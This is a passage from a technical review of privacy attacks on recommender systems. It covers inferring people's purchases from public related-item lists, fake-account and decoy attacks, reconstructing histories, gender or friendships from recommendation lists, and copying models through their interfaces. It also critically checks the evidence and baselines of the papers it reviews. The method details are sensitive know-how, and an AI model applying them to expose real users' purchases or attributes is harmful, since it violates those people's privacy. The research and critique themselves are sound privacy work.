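Suppose one of N users adds item t and nobody else does anything. If pᵢ is the share of users who have item i, the covariance between i and t rises by (1 − pᵢ)/N if this person already has i and falls by pᵢ/N if they don't. An attacker can therefore read the person's whole history from the signs of the changes, even on a large site, if the published numbers are precise enough. On a real site other people act at the same time, so the attacker looks for an item whose covariance rises with most of the items they already know the person has.

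Hunch also updated its figures in batches, so a new answer affected some covariances days before others. The attacker first checks which known answers have reached the published figures, by looking for increases in their covariances with one another. For each possible secret answer, the attacker then calculates

score = (processed known answers whose covariance with it rose) / (all processed known answers)

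If the update has processed 12 of 15 known answers and a candidate's covariance with nine of those 12 has risen, the candidate's score is 75%. The attacker accepts a candidate only if both its score and the number of supporting answers, here nine, are high enough.

### Tests on four live sites and a simulation

Calandrino and colleagues tested the attack on people whose records they could check, except on Amazon.

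| Test | People | Known about each person | How the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, volunteers | 5 | 15 answers | The volunteers' own answers | A third of the secret answers inferred without error |
| Hunch, invented users | 8 | 30 answers | Answers the researchers had chosen | 78% right when guessing every secret answer |
| LibraryThing (books) | 3 | 200 books | Public book collections | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
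| Last.fm (music) | 9 | 500 tracks | Public listening histories | For one user, 557 right out of 2,612, or 7 right at 70% accuracy |
| Amazon | 539 | About 120 reviewed items on average | Later reviews, if the customer wrote any | Accuracy unknown |
| Simulation with Netflix ratings | About 1,570 | At least 100 ratings | Ratings hidden from the attack | 4.5% of a month's transactions at 90% accuracy, or 7.5% at 80% |

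Hunch was the easiest target because it published exact numbers. But each volunteer had only five secret answers, so a third of all the secret answers is only about eight. Eight correct inferences out of eight are compatible with a true error rate of up to 31%. The volunteers also answered the known and secret questions together, on request, while the researchers were watching the figures. A real attacker would have to persuade the target to do the same.

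For the invented users, the attack got 74% of the secret answers right at one setting, while a predictor that used only the known answers and Hunch's statistics got 34%. This comparison overstates the attack's advantage. The researchers chose each invented user's answers according to how often real users gave them, apparently one question at a time. An invented user's known answers therefore gave no information about the secret ones, unlike a real person's, so the predictor could do little more than pick common answers.

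LibraryThing is a better test of ranked lists. It published two lists for each book, one of common titles and one of obscure titles, and updated them daily. The three users tested were unusually active, adding 30 to 40 books a month for four months. If the reported inferences cover the whole period, the attack found 3% to 5% of each user's new books at 90% accuracy, and about 20% at 50% accuracy. The 90% figure is based on about 18 inferences. Many errors involved public libraries, whose accounts held thousands of books, including everything the target owned. When such a library added a book, the attack could wrongly attribute it to the target.

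Slow updates made the attack harder on Last.fm. The site normally updated its lists about once a month, but during the test it updated them only once, after roughly four months, and changed its algorithm at the same time. One person's listening therefore had to stand out from four months of activity by millions of others. Last.fm also tended not to publish lists for unpopular tracks, where one person has the most influence. The attack still made some correct inferences, but even for the user with the best reported results, it made only about ten inferences, of which seven were correct (70% accuracy).

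On Amazon, the researchers followed active reviewers for a month and collected the top ten related items for everything each had reviewed. They made 290,182 inferences by counting every item that rose in at least one list. That is about 540 per customer, and most must have been wrong. Only 787 had support from five or more lists. The paper describes three inferences that the customers' later reviews supported. In one, a gay-themed film entered the lists for five items that a man had reviewed, and he reviewed the film within a month. He had already reviewed many gay-themed books and films, so someone could have guessed this from his taste. Calandrino and colleagues do not report how many of the 787 inferences later reviews supported, so the three cases are weak evidence of accuracy. Chen and colleagues say the attack was over 90% accurate on Amazon, but the original paper does not contain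 that figure.

The Netflix simulation is larger and easier to check. The researchers built a recommender from the ratings of 10,000 randomly chosen users and ran the attack on one month of activity. At 90% accuracy, the attack made about 68 correct inferences for roughly 1,570 people, so it correctly inferred nothing about most of them that month. The inferences were not obvious, since an ordinary predictor ranked half of the inferred films outside its top 1,000 for that person.

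Some conditions favoured the attacker. The simulated service published raw similarity scores every day, and each target had made half of their history public. The researchers used only about 2% of the 460,000 users in the dataset because the attack would have been much harder on the full set, where dozens of people would typically rate the same two films on a single day.

Narayanan (2011), one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post also called *You Might Also Like* that outside Hunch the attacks worked on only a small proportion of users. The evidence supports that claim. It also shows that combining thousands of people's purchases in one list does not guarantee that each person's purchases stay private.

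### Fake accounts that copy the target

Calandrino and colleagues also described an active attack on an older type of recommender, which finds the k users most similar to a person and recommends what those neighbours chose. The attacker creates k fake accounts and gives each one the items the target is known to have. Each fake account's nearest neighbours should then be the other k − 1 fakes and the target. Because the fakes all hold the same items, any new item recommended to them must come from the target.

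Suppose the service uses k = 3 neighbours on the film table from the start, and the attacker knows that Ben has watched Crypt and Howl. The attacker creates three fake accounts that watch both films. Ben's cosine similarity to each fake is 2/√(2×3), or 0.82, compared with 0.50 for Ana and 0.41 for Chloe. Each fake's neighbours are therefore the other two fakes and Ben, so the service recommends Fang to them, because Ben has watched it.

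If the attacker instead knew about Crypt and Fang, the attack would fail. Ana has watched exactly those two films, so her similarity to the fakes is 1 and she takes Ben's place. Because she has watched no others, the attacker learns nothing.

Calandrino and colleagues estimated that about eight known items would be enough on a service with hundreds of thousands of users, but did not test the attack. Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack*, using MovieLens-100K with ten fake accounts and ten neighbours each. Even when the attacker knew half of the target's ratings, less than half of the guesses about the rest were correct. When the attacker knew less than half, almost no fake account got the ideal set of neighbours. At 30%, about a quarter of the fake accounts still had the target as a neighbour, so they received some of the target's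 films mixed with other people's. When the researchers attacked a quarter of the users at once, the groups of fake accounts interfered with each other and accuracy fell sharply.

Frey and colleagues attribute the poor results to how similar real users are to one another. All but 45 of the 943 users were perfectly similar to at least one other user. But the software they used compares two people only on the films both have rated. Any two people with exactly one film in common are therefore perfectly similar, even if one gave it two stars and the other five, because 2×5 divided by 2×5 is 1. Much of the protection may come from this formula, and Frey and colleagues acknowledge that another version could give different results.

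Counting every item might not make the attack work. A fake account with eight of a target's 100 items has a similarity to the target of 8/√(8×100), or 0.28. A stranger who has 20 items, including four of those eight, has a similarity to the fake account of 4/√(8×20), or 0.32, and is therefore the closer neighbour. Eight items may be enough to identify someone in a database but not to make that person the fake account's nearest neighbour.

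### Finding purchases from before the attack

The passive attack can detect only purchases made while the attacker is watching. *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques* (Hidano, Murakami and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses fake accounts to find earlier purchases. The attacker chooses a sensitive item and several harmless "decoys" that the recommender would normally show to few people. The fake accounts then rate items so that the recommender treats the decoys as similar to the sensitive item. After its next training, the recommender starts showing the decoys to people who once chose the sensitive item.

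The film table can illustrate this with the simpler item-based recommender. Suppose Crypt is the sensitive film, Vows is the decoy, and three fake users watch only those two. Crypt then has five viewers and Vows four, with three in common, so their similarity is 3/√(5×4), or about 0.67. Ana's top-2 list changes from Howl and Roses to Howl and Vows, which reveals that she watched Crypt. Neither Chloe nor Eva has watched Crypt. Chloe isn't recommended Vows, but Eva is, because she likes romances. An attacker can reduce such false positives by using several decoys and inferring that someone watched Crypt only if they are recommended most of them.

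Hidano and colleagues attacked matrix factorisation, where the attacker has to move the items' vectors. They choose the fake ratings to minimise

Σ‖vₓ − v′ᵧ‖² + Σ‖vₓ − v′ₓ‖² + μΣ‖v − v′‖²

Here x is a sensitive item, y is a decoy, and v and v′ are item vectors before and after the fake accounts join. The first term pulls the decoys towards the sensitive item's old position, and the second keeps the sensitive item there. The last term limits the total change across all items, to make the fake accounts harder to notice. A larger μ gives more weight to hiding them.

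One test used visits to 1,983 places in Manhattan by 1,722 users of Foursquare, an app for recording where people go. The sensitive item was a hospital that 18 of the users had visited, and the decoys were a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line. With 86 fake accounts, everyone who received all three decoys had visited the hospital, and the attack found half of the hospital's visitors. A random accusation would have been right about 1% of the time. In a second test, on 814 MovieLens users, the sensitive fact was a five-star rating for a film about adultery. With 41 fake accounts, 74.6% of the accusations were correct, and the attack found 23.5% of the people who gave that rating.

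These results are much stronger than those from public lists, but the attacker also needs much more. Hidano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the recommender's item vectors, though the attacker can estimate them from public ratings with some loss of accuracy. They also assume that the attacker can see the harmless part of each person's recommendations, for example because people share them on social media. Few people are likely to publish enough of their recommendations to reveal three specific decoys among five suggestions. The fakes also outnumbered the hospital's real visitors by almost five to one, so a popular item would probably require many more fakes.

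Hidano and colleagues conclude that the attack can avoid detection, but in their own results an anomaly detector caught every fake account when μ was zero. At the settings they highlight, it still caught about 42% of the fake accounts on Foursquare and 72% on MovieLens. The share of correct accusations fell to 70.8% on Foursquare and 42.5% on MovieLens, and the paper does not describe removing the detected accounts before measuring that share.

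### What has changed since 2011?

By May 2011, Hunch had already stopped publishing exact correlations, the easiest source of information for an attacker. Narayanan says the reasons had nothing to do with the research. Today's hosted services usually return related items without scores, so an attacker must rely on changes in rank.

Frequent updates help the attacker by separating one day's purchases from the next day's. Google's and Amazon's hosted services, with their daily and weekly retraining, are closer in update frequency to LibraryThing than to Last.fm. But a model trained on a year or more of purchases, like Google's Frequently Bought Together, gives each new purchase less weight.

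A larger catalogue can also help the attacker, because fewer people buy the same two items in the same week, while more customers make the attack harder. Calandrino and colleagues got their strongest results on smaller or newer sites, and concluded that customers of larger sites are generally safer. Hosted recommenders may add to the risk because they let small shops publish lists of related items without building their own system. A shop with a few hundred orders a week and thousands of obscure products is more like the vulnerable sites of 2011 than like Amazon.

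The effect of one purchase on related-item lists is harder to predict when the similarities come from learned vectors. If a shop counts shared buyers, a new purchase changes only the similarities that involve the purchased item, but in a neural recommender it can change every item's vector. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh et al., 2022) measured how the recommendation lists of four neural recommenders changed after one random interaction in the training data was deleted, added or replaced, with all other sources of randomness held fixed. The rankings changed for all users, although the recommenders' average accuracy hardly moved.

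A neural network therefore doesn't average away one person's action. But the passive attack needs the purchased item to move up the related-items lists of the person's other items, and widespread reshuffling could hide that pattern. Oh and colleagues studied personal recommendations on datasets with fewer than 5,000 users each, and did not try to infer from a changed list which interaction had caused the change.

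Nobody appears to have repeated the 2011 tests on a current site. Chen and colleagues, Frey and colleagues, and Hidano and colleagues ran their experiments on stored datasets. A repeat would be fairly cheap because it would need only volunteers who share their purchase histories and a program that saves the public lists every day.

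## What does a person's own recommendation list reveal about them?

Membership attacks start from a history the attacker already has. An attacker who sees only a person's recommendations, for instance in an exposure log, may instead want to infer their history, age, gender or friends.

In the film example, Ana's list is Howl, then Roses, and the service doesn't recommend films people have already watched. Howl suggests that Ana likes horror. Fang is a more popular horror film, so its absence suggests that Ana has already seen it. Both guesses are right. But Dev, who has watched only the three romances, also gets Howl first, because Chloe watched both Howl and Roses. Very different histories can produce similar lists, so the attacker needs a way to tell which history is most likely.

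### Running a recommender backwards

Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, trained a neural network to make such guesses. The network works backward from the items a recommender has just shown someone to predict what that person clicked before. The attacker doesn't need to know the recommender's algorithm or which of the shown items the person went on to click.

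The network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The simplest version works like this:

1. The encoder looks up a vector of 128 numbers for each shown item and averages these vectors into one, called c.
2. The decoder calculates a probability for every item in the catalogue, q = softmax(σ(Wc + b)). W and b are numbers that the network learns, σ is a fixed function, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1.
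3. During training, the attacker adjusts the item vectors, W and b to minimise −Σ y log q over people whose clicks are known. With five past clicks per person, y is almost 1/5 for each clicked item and almost zero for every other item. The sum shrinks as the network gives the true clicks more probability.
4. For the target, the attacker feeds in the shown items and takes the most probable items as guesses.

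Xin and colleagues also tried encoders that weigh the shown items differently, and decoders that work in sequence. A sequential decoder predicts the latest click first, then uses that prediction to predict the click before it, and so on back to the fifth.

The attack was tested on data from the question-and-answer site Zhihu (7,963 users and 64,573 answers) and on the news dataset MIND (94,057 users and 34,376 articles). In each test, the attacker saw ten items shown to a user and tried to recover the five clicks that came just before them. The network was trained on 80% of the users, and the final test used a different 10%.

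The main measure is recall, the share of the five true clicks that appear among the attacker's guesses. The paper's "recall@10" allows ten guesses per click, so the attacker gets up to 50 guesses in total.

| Method, with 50 guesses | Zhihu: recall | MIND: recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random items (calculated from catalogue size) | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Simplest network | 12.8% | 66.8% |
| Best network | 23.6% | 87.7% |

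On MIND, the best network found 4.4 of the five clicks on average, but at least 45 of its 50 guesses were usually wrong. On Zhihu, it found 1.2 clicks and made about 49 wrong guesses. The attacker therefore gets a shortlist and still has to pick out the real clicks.

Random guessing is also a weak comparison, because clicks concentrate on popular items. Xin and colleagues do not report how many clicks an attacker would find by guessing the 50 most popular items. On a news site, the items shown may also reveal the date of a visit, which makes that day's biggest stories good guesses. This could explain part of the much higher recall on MIND. Xin and colleagues instead suggest that Zhihu's users move between questions in ways that are hard for the network to model.

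The network does use the list, since the attack's success fell by about 40% when Xin and colleagues replaced a fifth of the shown items on Zhihu with random ones. But random items would also hide the list's date, so the drop doesn't show how much of the success came from personal information. A better test would give the network Ben's list from the same hour and have it predict Ana's clicks. If it found nearly as many as it did with Ana's list, her list would have added little.

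### Where would the attacker get other people's histories?

To train the network, the attacker needs pairs of lists and histories from other users of the same system. The experiments trained it on about 6,400 users from Zhihu and 75,000 from MIND. Xin and colleagues are mainly concerned about companies that guard click records but let other departments read the exposure logs. An employee with those logs would have plenty of lists but would still need a large sample of matching histories, while an outsider would normally have neither.

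An outsider could try to make the training pairs by opening accounts, clicking through invented histories and saving the resulting recommendation lists, though Xin and colleagues did not test this. A network trained on these pairs would learn what invented customers tend to click, so it might be inaccurate for real ones unless the attacker had good data on which items are popular.

An attacker without any pairs can still read a list for its themes, as with Howl and horror. MINER, the attack on single interactions by Zhong and colleagues, doesn't need pairs either. So an attacker may be able to check a specific suspicion without seeing other customers' histories, but there is no comparable evidence that they could reconstruct a whole history without them.

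### Can a list give away someone's gender?

In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) tried to predict people's attributes from their top-50 recommendation lists alone. They used two MovieLens datasets, with 845 and 5,755 users after filtering, and a Last.fm dataset with 836 listeners. Their recommender was a factorisation machine, which is similar to matrix factorisation but can also learn from personal details. They trained it with and without each attribute, then trained a simple classifier on the lists of four-fifths of the users and tested it on the rest.

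All three datasets record gender as one of two values, and one value is more common than the other. Slokom and colleagues therefore use the F1 score instead of accuracy. For each gender,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of people given that label who really have that gender, and R is the share of people of that gender who get the label. Averaging the two scores gives both genders equal weight.

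Two ways of guessing gender without a recommendation list give baselines for the average F1 score. If the majority gender's share of the population is m, someone who always guesses that gender scores 2m/(1 + m) for it and zero for the other, an average of m/(1 + m). For someone who guesses at random in the same proportions as the population, precision and recall for each gender both equal that gender's share, so the two F1 scores also equal the shares and average 0.5.

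| Dataset | Always the majority | Random, in proportion | From lists, trained without gender | From lists, trained with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.420 | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.535 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.419 | 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| Last.fm | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.508 |

Slokom and colleagues conclude that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal, because every score from the lists is higher than the baseline in the first column. They call this baseline a random classifier, although it always picks the most common value. Random guessing scores higher than this baseline, and only one of the six list scores is clearly above random guessing. A low F1 score doesn't rule out a signal, since a classifier that favours the majority value can rank people fairly well and still score about 0.5. But these results provide little evidence that a stranger could learn someone's gender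 from a list.

The results for age, occupation and location are harder to interpret. Always guessing the same one of the seven age groups can give an average F1 of at most 1/7, or 0.143, but Slokom and colleagues report 0.166 and 0.182 for that strategy. They probably averaged these scores in another way.

Including an attribute in training had a mixed effect on the scores. On MovieLens-100K, it raised the score for gender by 0.049, for occupation by 0.026 and for US state by 0.016, but lowered the score for age by 0.020. On the other two datasets, no score changed by more than 0.014. Scores varied between test groups by up to 0.033 (one standard deviation), and only the increase for gender on MovieLens-100K was larger than that. On MovieLens-1M, including gender also made the recommendations slightly less accurate, so a service may gain nothing by collecting it.

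### Adding knowledge about items and other users

*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports higher scores with a more elaborate attack called RAPI. If the attacker has the histories of some other users, RAPI trains three standard recommenders on them and keeps the one whose lists overlap most with the target system's. In the MovieLens-1M test, the closest match shared about 62% of its top-20 items with the target system. RAPI takes item vectors from the chosen recommender and fills gaps with vectors made from item titles. It then adds 30 similar items to the person's list of 20, and a classifier learns how much weight to give each item.

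The table shows how often the attacks predicted gender correctly on MovieLens-1M. Each range covers tests in which between 10% and 90% of users had revealed their gender to the attacker. For the last attack, the number of users whose histories the attacker had also varied.

| What the attacker has besides the target's list | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Other users' lists and genders | 68–71% |
| The same, plus item titles | 73–74% |
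| The same, plus other users' histories | 75–76% |

Zhang and Liu compare these figures with those of other attacks, but their results tables don't include a baseline that ignores the list and always guesses the most common gender. Slokom and colleagues' majority score of 0.419 implies that about 72% of MovieLens-1M users have the same gender, so this baseline would do at least as well as the attack in the first row. The best attack, at 76.4%, is right for only about four more people in a hundred than the baseline.

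The F1 scores suggest that the lists may contain more information about gender than the accuracy shows. The first row's scores are about 0.64, well above the 0.5 of random guessing if Zhang and Liu gave both genders equal weight. But if they weighted the genders by size, always guessing the majority would already score 0.60.

A missing baseline can also make an attack seem robust. Against a recommender designed to hide gender, the version of RAPI that uses item titles was still right 72% of the time. Always guessing the majority gender would do as well, so the attacker may have learned nothing from the lists. Zhang and Liu nevertheless treat the small drop in accuracy as a sign of the attack's strength.

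### What could the attacker have guessed anyway?

Predicting a person's attributes from their recommendation list is different from predicting them from their own ratings, which needs no recommender. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which a simple classifier predicted people's gender from their film ratings. If a service doesn't know someone's gender, its list can't contain more information about it than the history that produced the list, so an attacker who already has the history learns nothing more about gender from the list. If the service does use the person's gender, the list may add something, which is why the comparison by Slokom and colleagues matters.

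Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, make a similar comparison for classifiers. Imputation means filling in a missing value from what is known about the person and the population, without using the model under attack. In one test, the attacker knew most of each patient's hospital record and had to guess the patient's ethnicity. The best black-box attack was right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for both imputation and always guessing the most common ethnicity. Some other attacks did worse than always guessing the most common ethnicity.

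The model was more useful to attackers who knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans also looked at the 100 patients that each method was most confident were Hispanic:

| Records the attacker had from the same population | Imputation: share correct | Black-box attack: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% |

With 50 records, the attacker learned patterns from the model that a larger sample would have provided anyway.

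The comparison only partly applies to recommenders. In the hospital test, the attacker already had the personal facts, and the model supplied at most the general pattern. A recommendation list is itself a new personal fact, because the service calculated it from a private history. If Finn's list lets an attacker make a more accurate guess about Finn than they could without it, the list has revealed something about Finn, even though Finn was not in the training data and the link between films and gender is a general one.

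Accuracy on the most confident guesses would also be a better test of what lists reveal than average accuracy. Four extra correct answers in a hundred could mean that everyone's list reveals a little, or that a few people's lists reveal a great deal. Neither Slokom and colleagues nor Zhang and Liu report accuracy for the most confident guesses alone.

The strongest evidence that personalised content can reveal more about a person than population statistics do comes from advertising. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. A language model described each ad, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile. The model inferred education, employment status and party preference more accurately than guesses based on census data, and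 at least as well as human judges. Unlike the attacks on recommendation lists, this method needed no examples from people whose attributes were known.

An attacker could give a language model a list of films in the same way. The results might be much weaker than with ads, because advertisers choose whom to reach and Facebook knows far more about its users than which films they watch. An attacker could also see hundreds of ads per person, compared with 20 or 50 recommendations in the experiments on lists.

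### Can two lists reveal a friendship?

Some recommenders also use social ties, on the assumption that friends like similar things. If Ana and Ben are friends on such a service, Ben's viewing can influence Ana's list and vice versa. He and colleagues describe an attack by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that uses the resulting similarity to infer who knows whom:

1. The attacker collects many users' top-K lists and builds a graph that links each user to the items on their list.
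2. The attacker obtains a separate social graph in which the friendships are known.
3. One neural network learns vectors from the social graph, to capture how friends resemble each other. A second learns vectors from the graph of recommendations, to capture people's tastes.
4. The attacker combines the vectors for each pair of people, and a classifier trained on known pairs predicts whether the two are friends.

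The attacker needs both people's lists, and many others besides, which someone with exposure logs or an access key might have.

Similar lists are weak evidence of friendship, because strangers often share tastes. Even people with different tastes can get similar lists. In the film example, Ana and Dev have no film in common, but Howl is at the top of both their lists. Friendships are also rare among all possible pairs of users. If a service has 1,000 users with ten friends each, there are 5,000 friendships among 499,500 pairs, or about 1%. An attack that flags 80% of friendships and 5% of other pairs would correctly flag 4,000 pairs and wrongly flag about 24,700, so only 14% of the flagged pairs would be friends.

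A fair test would compare guesses based on the lists with guesses based on other things the attacker knows, such as where the two people live or work. Researchers could also compare friends with strangers who have equally similar histories, to check whether the lists reveal more than shared taste.

Even a correct answer doesn't show that the friendship was in the training data. Ana and Ben might be friends who never connected on the service, and get similar lists because they watch the same films. The attack would then be right about a friendship the recommender had no record of. He et al. point out that finding a tie and proving that it was in the training data are the same task only if the social graph used to check the answers is identical to the one used for training. Testing whether the link between Ana and Ben was in the training data would require comparing lists from recommenders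 trained with and without it.

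## Can the model be copied through its interface, and does a copy expose people?

An attacker who can submit their own histories to the recommender can collect many thousands of recommendation lists, instead of seeing only one person's, and use them to train a surrogate model, or copy. The copy runs on the attacker's computer, where they can read its scores and item vectors and send it as many requests as they like.

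There is good evidence that such copying works, but much less that a copy exposes the people in the training data.

### Copying from invented histories

In 2021, Yue and colleagues showed that an attacker can copy a sequential recommender without any of its training data. The method has four steps:

1. The attacker starts an invented history with a random item and asks the target what should come next.
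2. The attacker picks an item from the returned list of 100, adds it to the history and asks again, until the history has 50 or 200 items.
3. The attacker does this for thousands of histories and saves every list.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate to put the listed items in the target's order.

Histories that follow the target's own predictions look more like real ones than random sequences do.

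The lists contain no scores, so the surrogate has to learn from the order alone. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the surrogate's scores for the K listed items, in the target's order, and let n₁, n₂ and so on be its scores for K random items from the catalogue. Training minimises

1/(K − 1) × Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/K × Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂)

The first sum grows when an item's score does not exceed the next item's by at least λ₁. The second grows when a listed item's score does not exceed a random item's by at least λ₂.

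Suppose the target's list is Howl, then Roses, and both margins are 0.5. The surrogate scores Howl 0.6 and Roses 0.9, and it scores two random films, Paris and Vows, 0.2 and 0.3. The first term is 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, because the surrogate ranks Roses above Howl. In the second term, Howl scores only 0.4 above Paris, which adds 0.1, and Roses scores 0.6 above Vows, which exceeds the margin and adds nothing, so the average is 0.05. The total loss is 0.85. If training moves Howl to 1.5 and Roses to 1.0, the loss drops to zero.

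Yue and colleagues judge a copy by Agreement@10, the share of the target's top ten items that also appear in the copy's top ten, in any order. They tested three sequential recommenders: the recurrent neural network NARM and the Transformers SASRec and BERT4Rec. With 5,000 invented histories and a copy of the same architecture as the target, Agreement@10 averaged 0.574, compared with 0.452 for random histories. It ranged from 0.593 to 0.747 on MovieLens-1M and on data from the video game shop Steam, but only from 0.291 to 0.425 on Amazon Beauty, which has 54,542 products and about nine interactions per user. Models trained on denser data were easier to copy. When every user and product in Amazon Beauty had at least five interactions, the copy of SASRec scored 0.651, and with a minimum of eight it scored 0.791.

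A copy can recommend well without closely matching the target's recommendations. On MovieLens, a copy of NARM trained using random histories ranked the user's true next film in the top ten 80.9% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the target. This test was fairly easy because it ranked the film against only 100 random ones. However, only 60.5% of the copy's top ten matched the target's. That copy might satisfy a competitor, but it is poorly suited to finding one person's influence on the target.

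### How many requests does it take?

Yue and colleagues count each history as one query, although the attacker collects a list after every item. Their 5,000 queries therefore produce about 250,000 lists if each history has 50 items, and a million if each has 200. A key holder could collect that many in under an hour at the rate limits on Amazon's service. A shop's customer who clicked every two seconds, day and night, would need almost six days to make 250,000 clicks.

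Yue and colleagues report that more histories improve the copy quickly at first and then hardly at all. Wang, Su and colleagues (*Sim4Rec*, 2025) reran the method with 1,000 queries and compared it with their own, which is designed to waste fewer queries. The last column gives the original results with 5,000 queries, which come from separately trained target models.

| Target, copied with the same architecture | Yue's method, 1,000 | Sim4Rec, 1,000 | Yue's method, 5,000 |
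|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens-1M | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.747 |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.502 | 0.723 | 0.662 |
| NARM, Steam | 0.611 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.502 | 0.645 | 0.702 |
| NARM, Amazon Beauty | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.425 |
| SASRec, Amazon Beauty | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.357 |

Yue's invented histories contain too many popular items and too many repeats. Sim4Rec makes both less likely, then trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce histories like the corrected ones. It rewards the generator for histories on which the copy and the target disagree, and trains the copy on those histories until the two agree, so the queries go mostly to histories where the copy can still improve.

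Sim4Rec improves most on Yue's method when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture. With a NARM surrogate and a SASRec target on MovieLens, Yue's method scored 0.354 and Sim4Rec scored 0.644. With the same models on Amazon Beauty, Yue's method scored only 0.075 and Sim4Rec 0.192, so a thousand queries did not produce a useful copy of a model with a large, sparse catalogue.

### A language model as the customer

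In Yue's method, the imaginary customer picks from each list more or less at random. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a language model, GPT-4o-mini, choose instead. GPT-4o-mini receives the titles of the recommended items in shuffled order, because it otherwise tends to pick those near the top. Once the history is long enough, it also writes a one-sentence description of the customer's tastes, which is included in every later prompt to keep the choices consistent.

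The attacker mixes these histories with random ones, drawing enough random items to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. That takes about 2.3 draws per catalogue item. For Amazon Beauty, that is roughly 126,000 draws, enough to fill half of 5,000 histories of 50 items each.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets (Amazon Beauty, Amazon's video games and Steam), again with 5,000 histories and a surrogate of the target's architecture. Averaging their nine results for each kind of history gives:

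| Source of the histories | Average Agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Random picks from the target's lists (Yue's method) | 0.565 |
| The language model's picks from the target's lists | 0.595 |
| Random items from the whole catalogue | 0.627 |
| The language model's picks plus random items | 0.697 |
| Real histories from the training data | 0.714 |

The language model's picks score three points higher than random picks, and adding the random items raises the score by another ten. So most of the improvement comes from showing the target model products that it seldom recommends. For BERT4Rec on Amazon Beauty, random items alone scored higher (0.701) than the full method (0.674).

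Copying the model is cheap. Running the language model for one attack on Amazon Beauty cost $7.69 and took under two hours when it picked five items at a time, or about $38 when it picked one. Not knowing the target's architecture is a bigger problem. When the surrogate's architecture didn't match, average agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.25 on Amazon Beauty, from 0.63 to 0.17 on the video games and from 0.78 to 0.50 on Steam. But unlike in a membership attack, the attacker can check a copy against the target's answers to new histories, so they could try several architectures and keep the best.

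### Other ways to improve a copy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, keep Yue's loss and add a second one based on each item's position in the list. The item in place j gets the value 0.97ʲ⁻¹, and a softmax turns these values into target probabilities for the surrogate. In a list of 100, the top item gets nearly seven times the weight of the last. They justify this weighting by the fact that people pay less attention to items further down a list, but a recommender's hidden scores need not fall in the same way.

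Their Agreement@10 ranged from 0.362 to 0.782 and beat Yue's method in all nine tests, by 1 to 11 points. They state no query budget, but several of their figures for Yue's method match the published ones for 5,000 histories. A copying error probably inflates the largest gain, from 0.607 to 0.721 for BERT4Rec on Steam. Yue's paper reports an agreement of 0.667 there, not 0.607, and the other three measurements in that row match the paper exactly.

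*Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) considers an attacker who holds a tenth or less of the real data. Zhao, Sun and colleagues also tried adding short histories from a few real users. This raised the average for Yue's method from 0.565 to 0.651 but left their own at about 0.70, so an attacker with good invented data may not need a small leak of real data to copy the model.

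Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, try to keep the surrogate from fitting the invented data too closely. A generator supplies the interactions, and the surrogate uses graph convolution, which builds each user's or item's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours in the network of interactions. Against LightGCN, a recommender that also uses graph convolution, they report a 17.4% improvement over a method that needs data. This is a relative gain, so it can't be compared with the agreement scores above.

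Comparisons between papers are unreliable. Copying BERT4Rec on Amazon Beauty with 5,000 random histories gave an agreement of 0.043 in Yue's experiments and 0.701 in those of Zhao, Sun and colleagues. The details of how each team trained its models evidently affect agreement more than most of the improvements the teams report.

### What the attacker still needs

The sequential methods all need an interface that returns recommendations for invented histories. Key holders can submit such histories directly on many services, but customers can create them only by clicking on items. The methods also assume that the attacker knows the whole catalogue, and the language model needs item titles too. An attacker without a catalogue could build one by following recommendations from item to item, but it would lack any products that the target never shows.

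The experiments by Yue, by Wang and Su, and by Zhao and Sun used lists of 100 items, several times longer than the usual row of recommendations. Zhao, Sun and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 and found that longer lists gave closer copies. The researchers copied models they had trained themselves, and these did not change while they collected the answers. A real service may retrain its model during the attack, and the surrogate would also learn any promotions in the lists as if they were the model's output.

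### Using a copy to look for members

When non-members like Finn also get personal lists, attacks that look for the contrast between personal and popular lists have nothing to find. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, try to get around this with a copy:

1. The attacker fits a surrogate to the target's lists. One loss puts listed items above unlisted ones, and another keeps the listed items in order.
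2. The attacker trains a classifier on a shadow recommender's outputs, as in the shadow attack.
3. For the person under attack, the attacker computes the classifier's input from the surrogate instead of the target.

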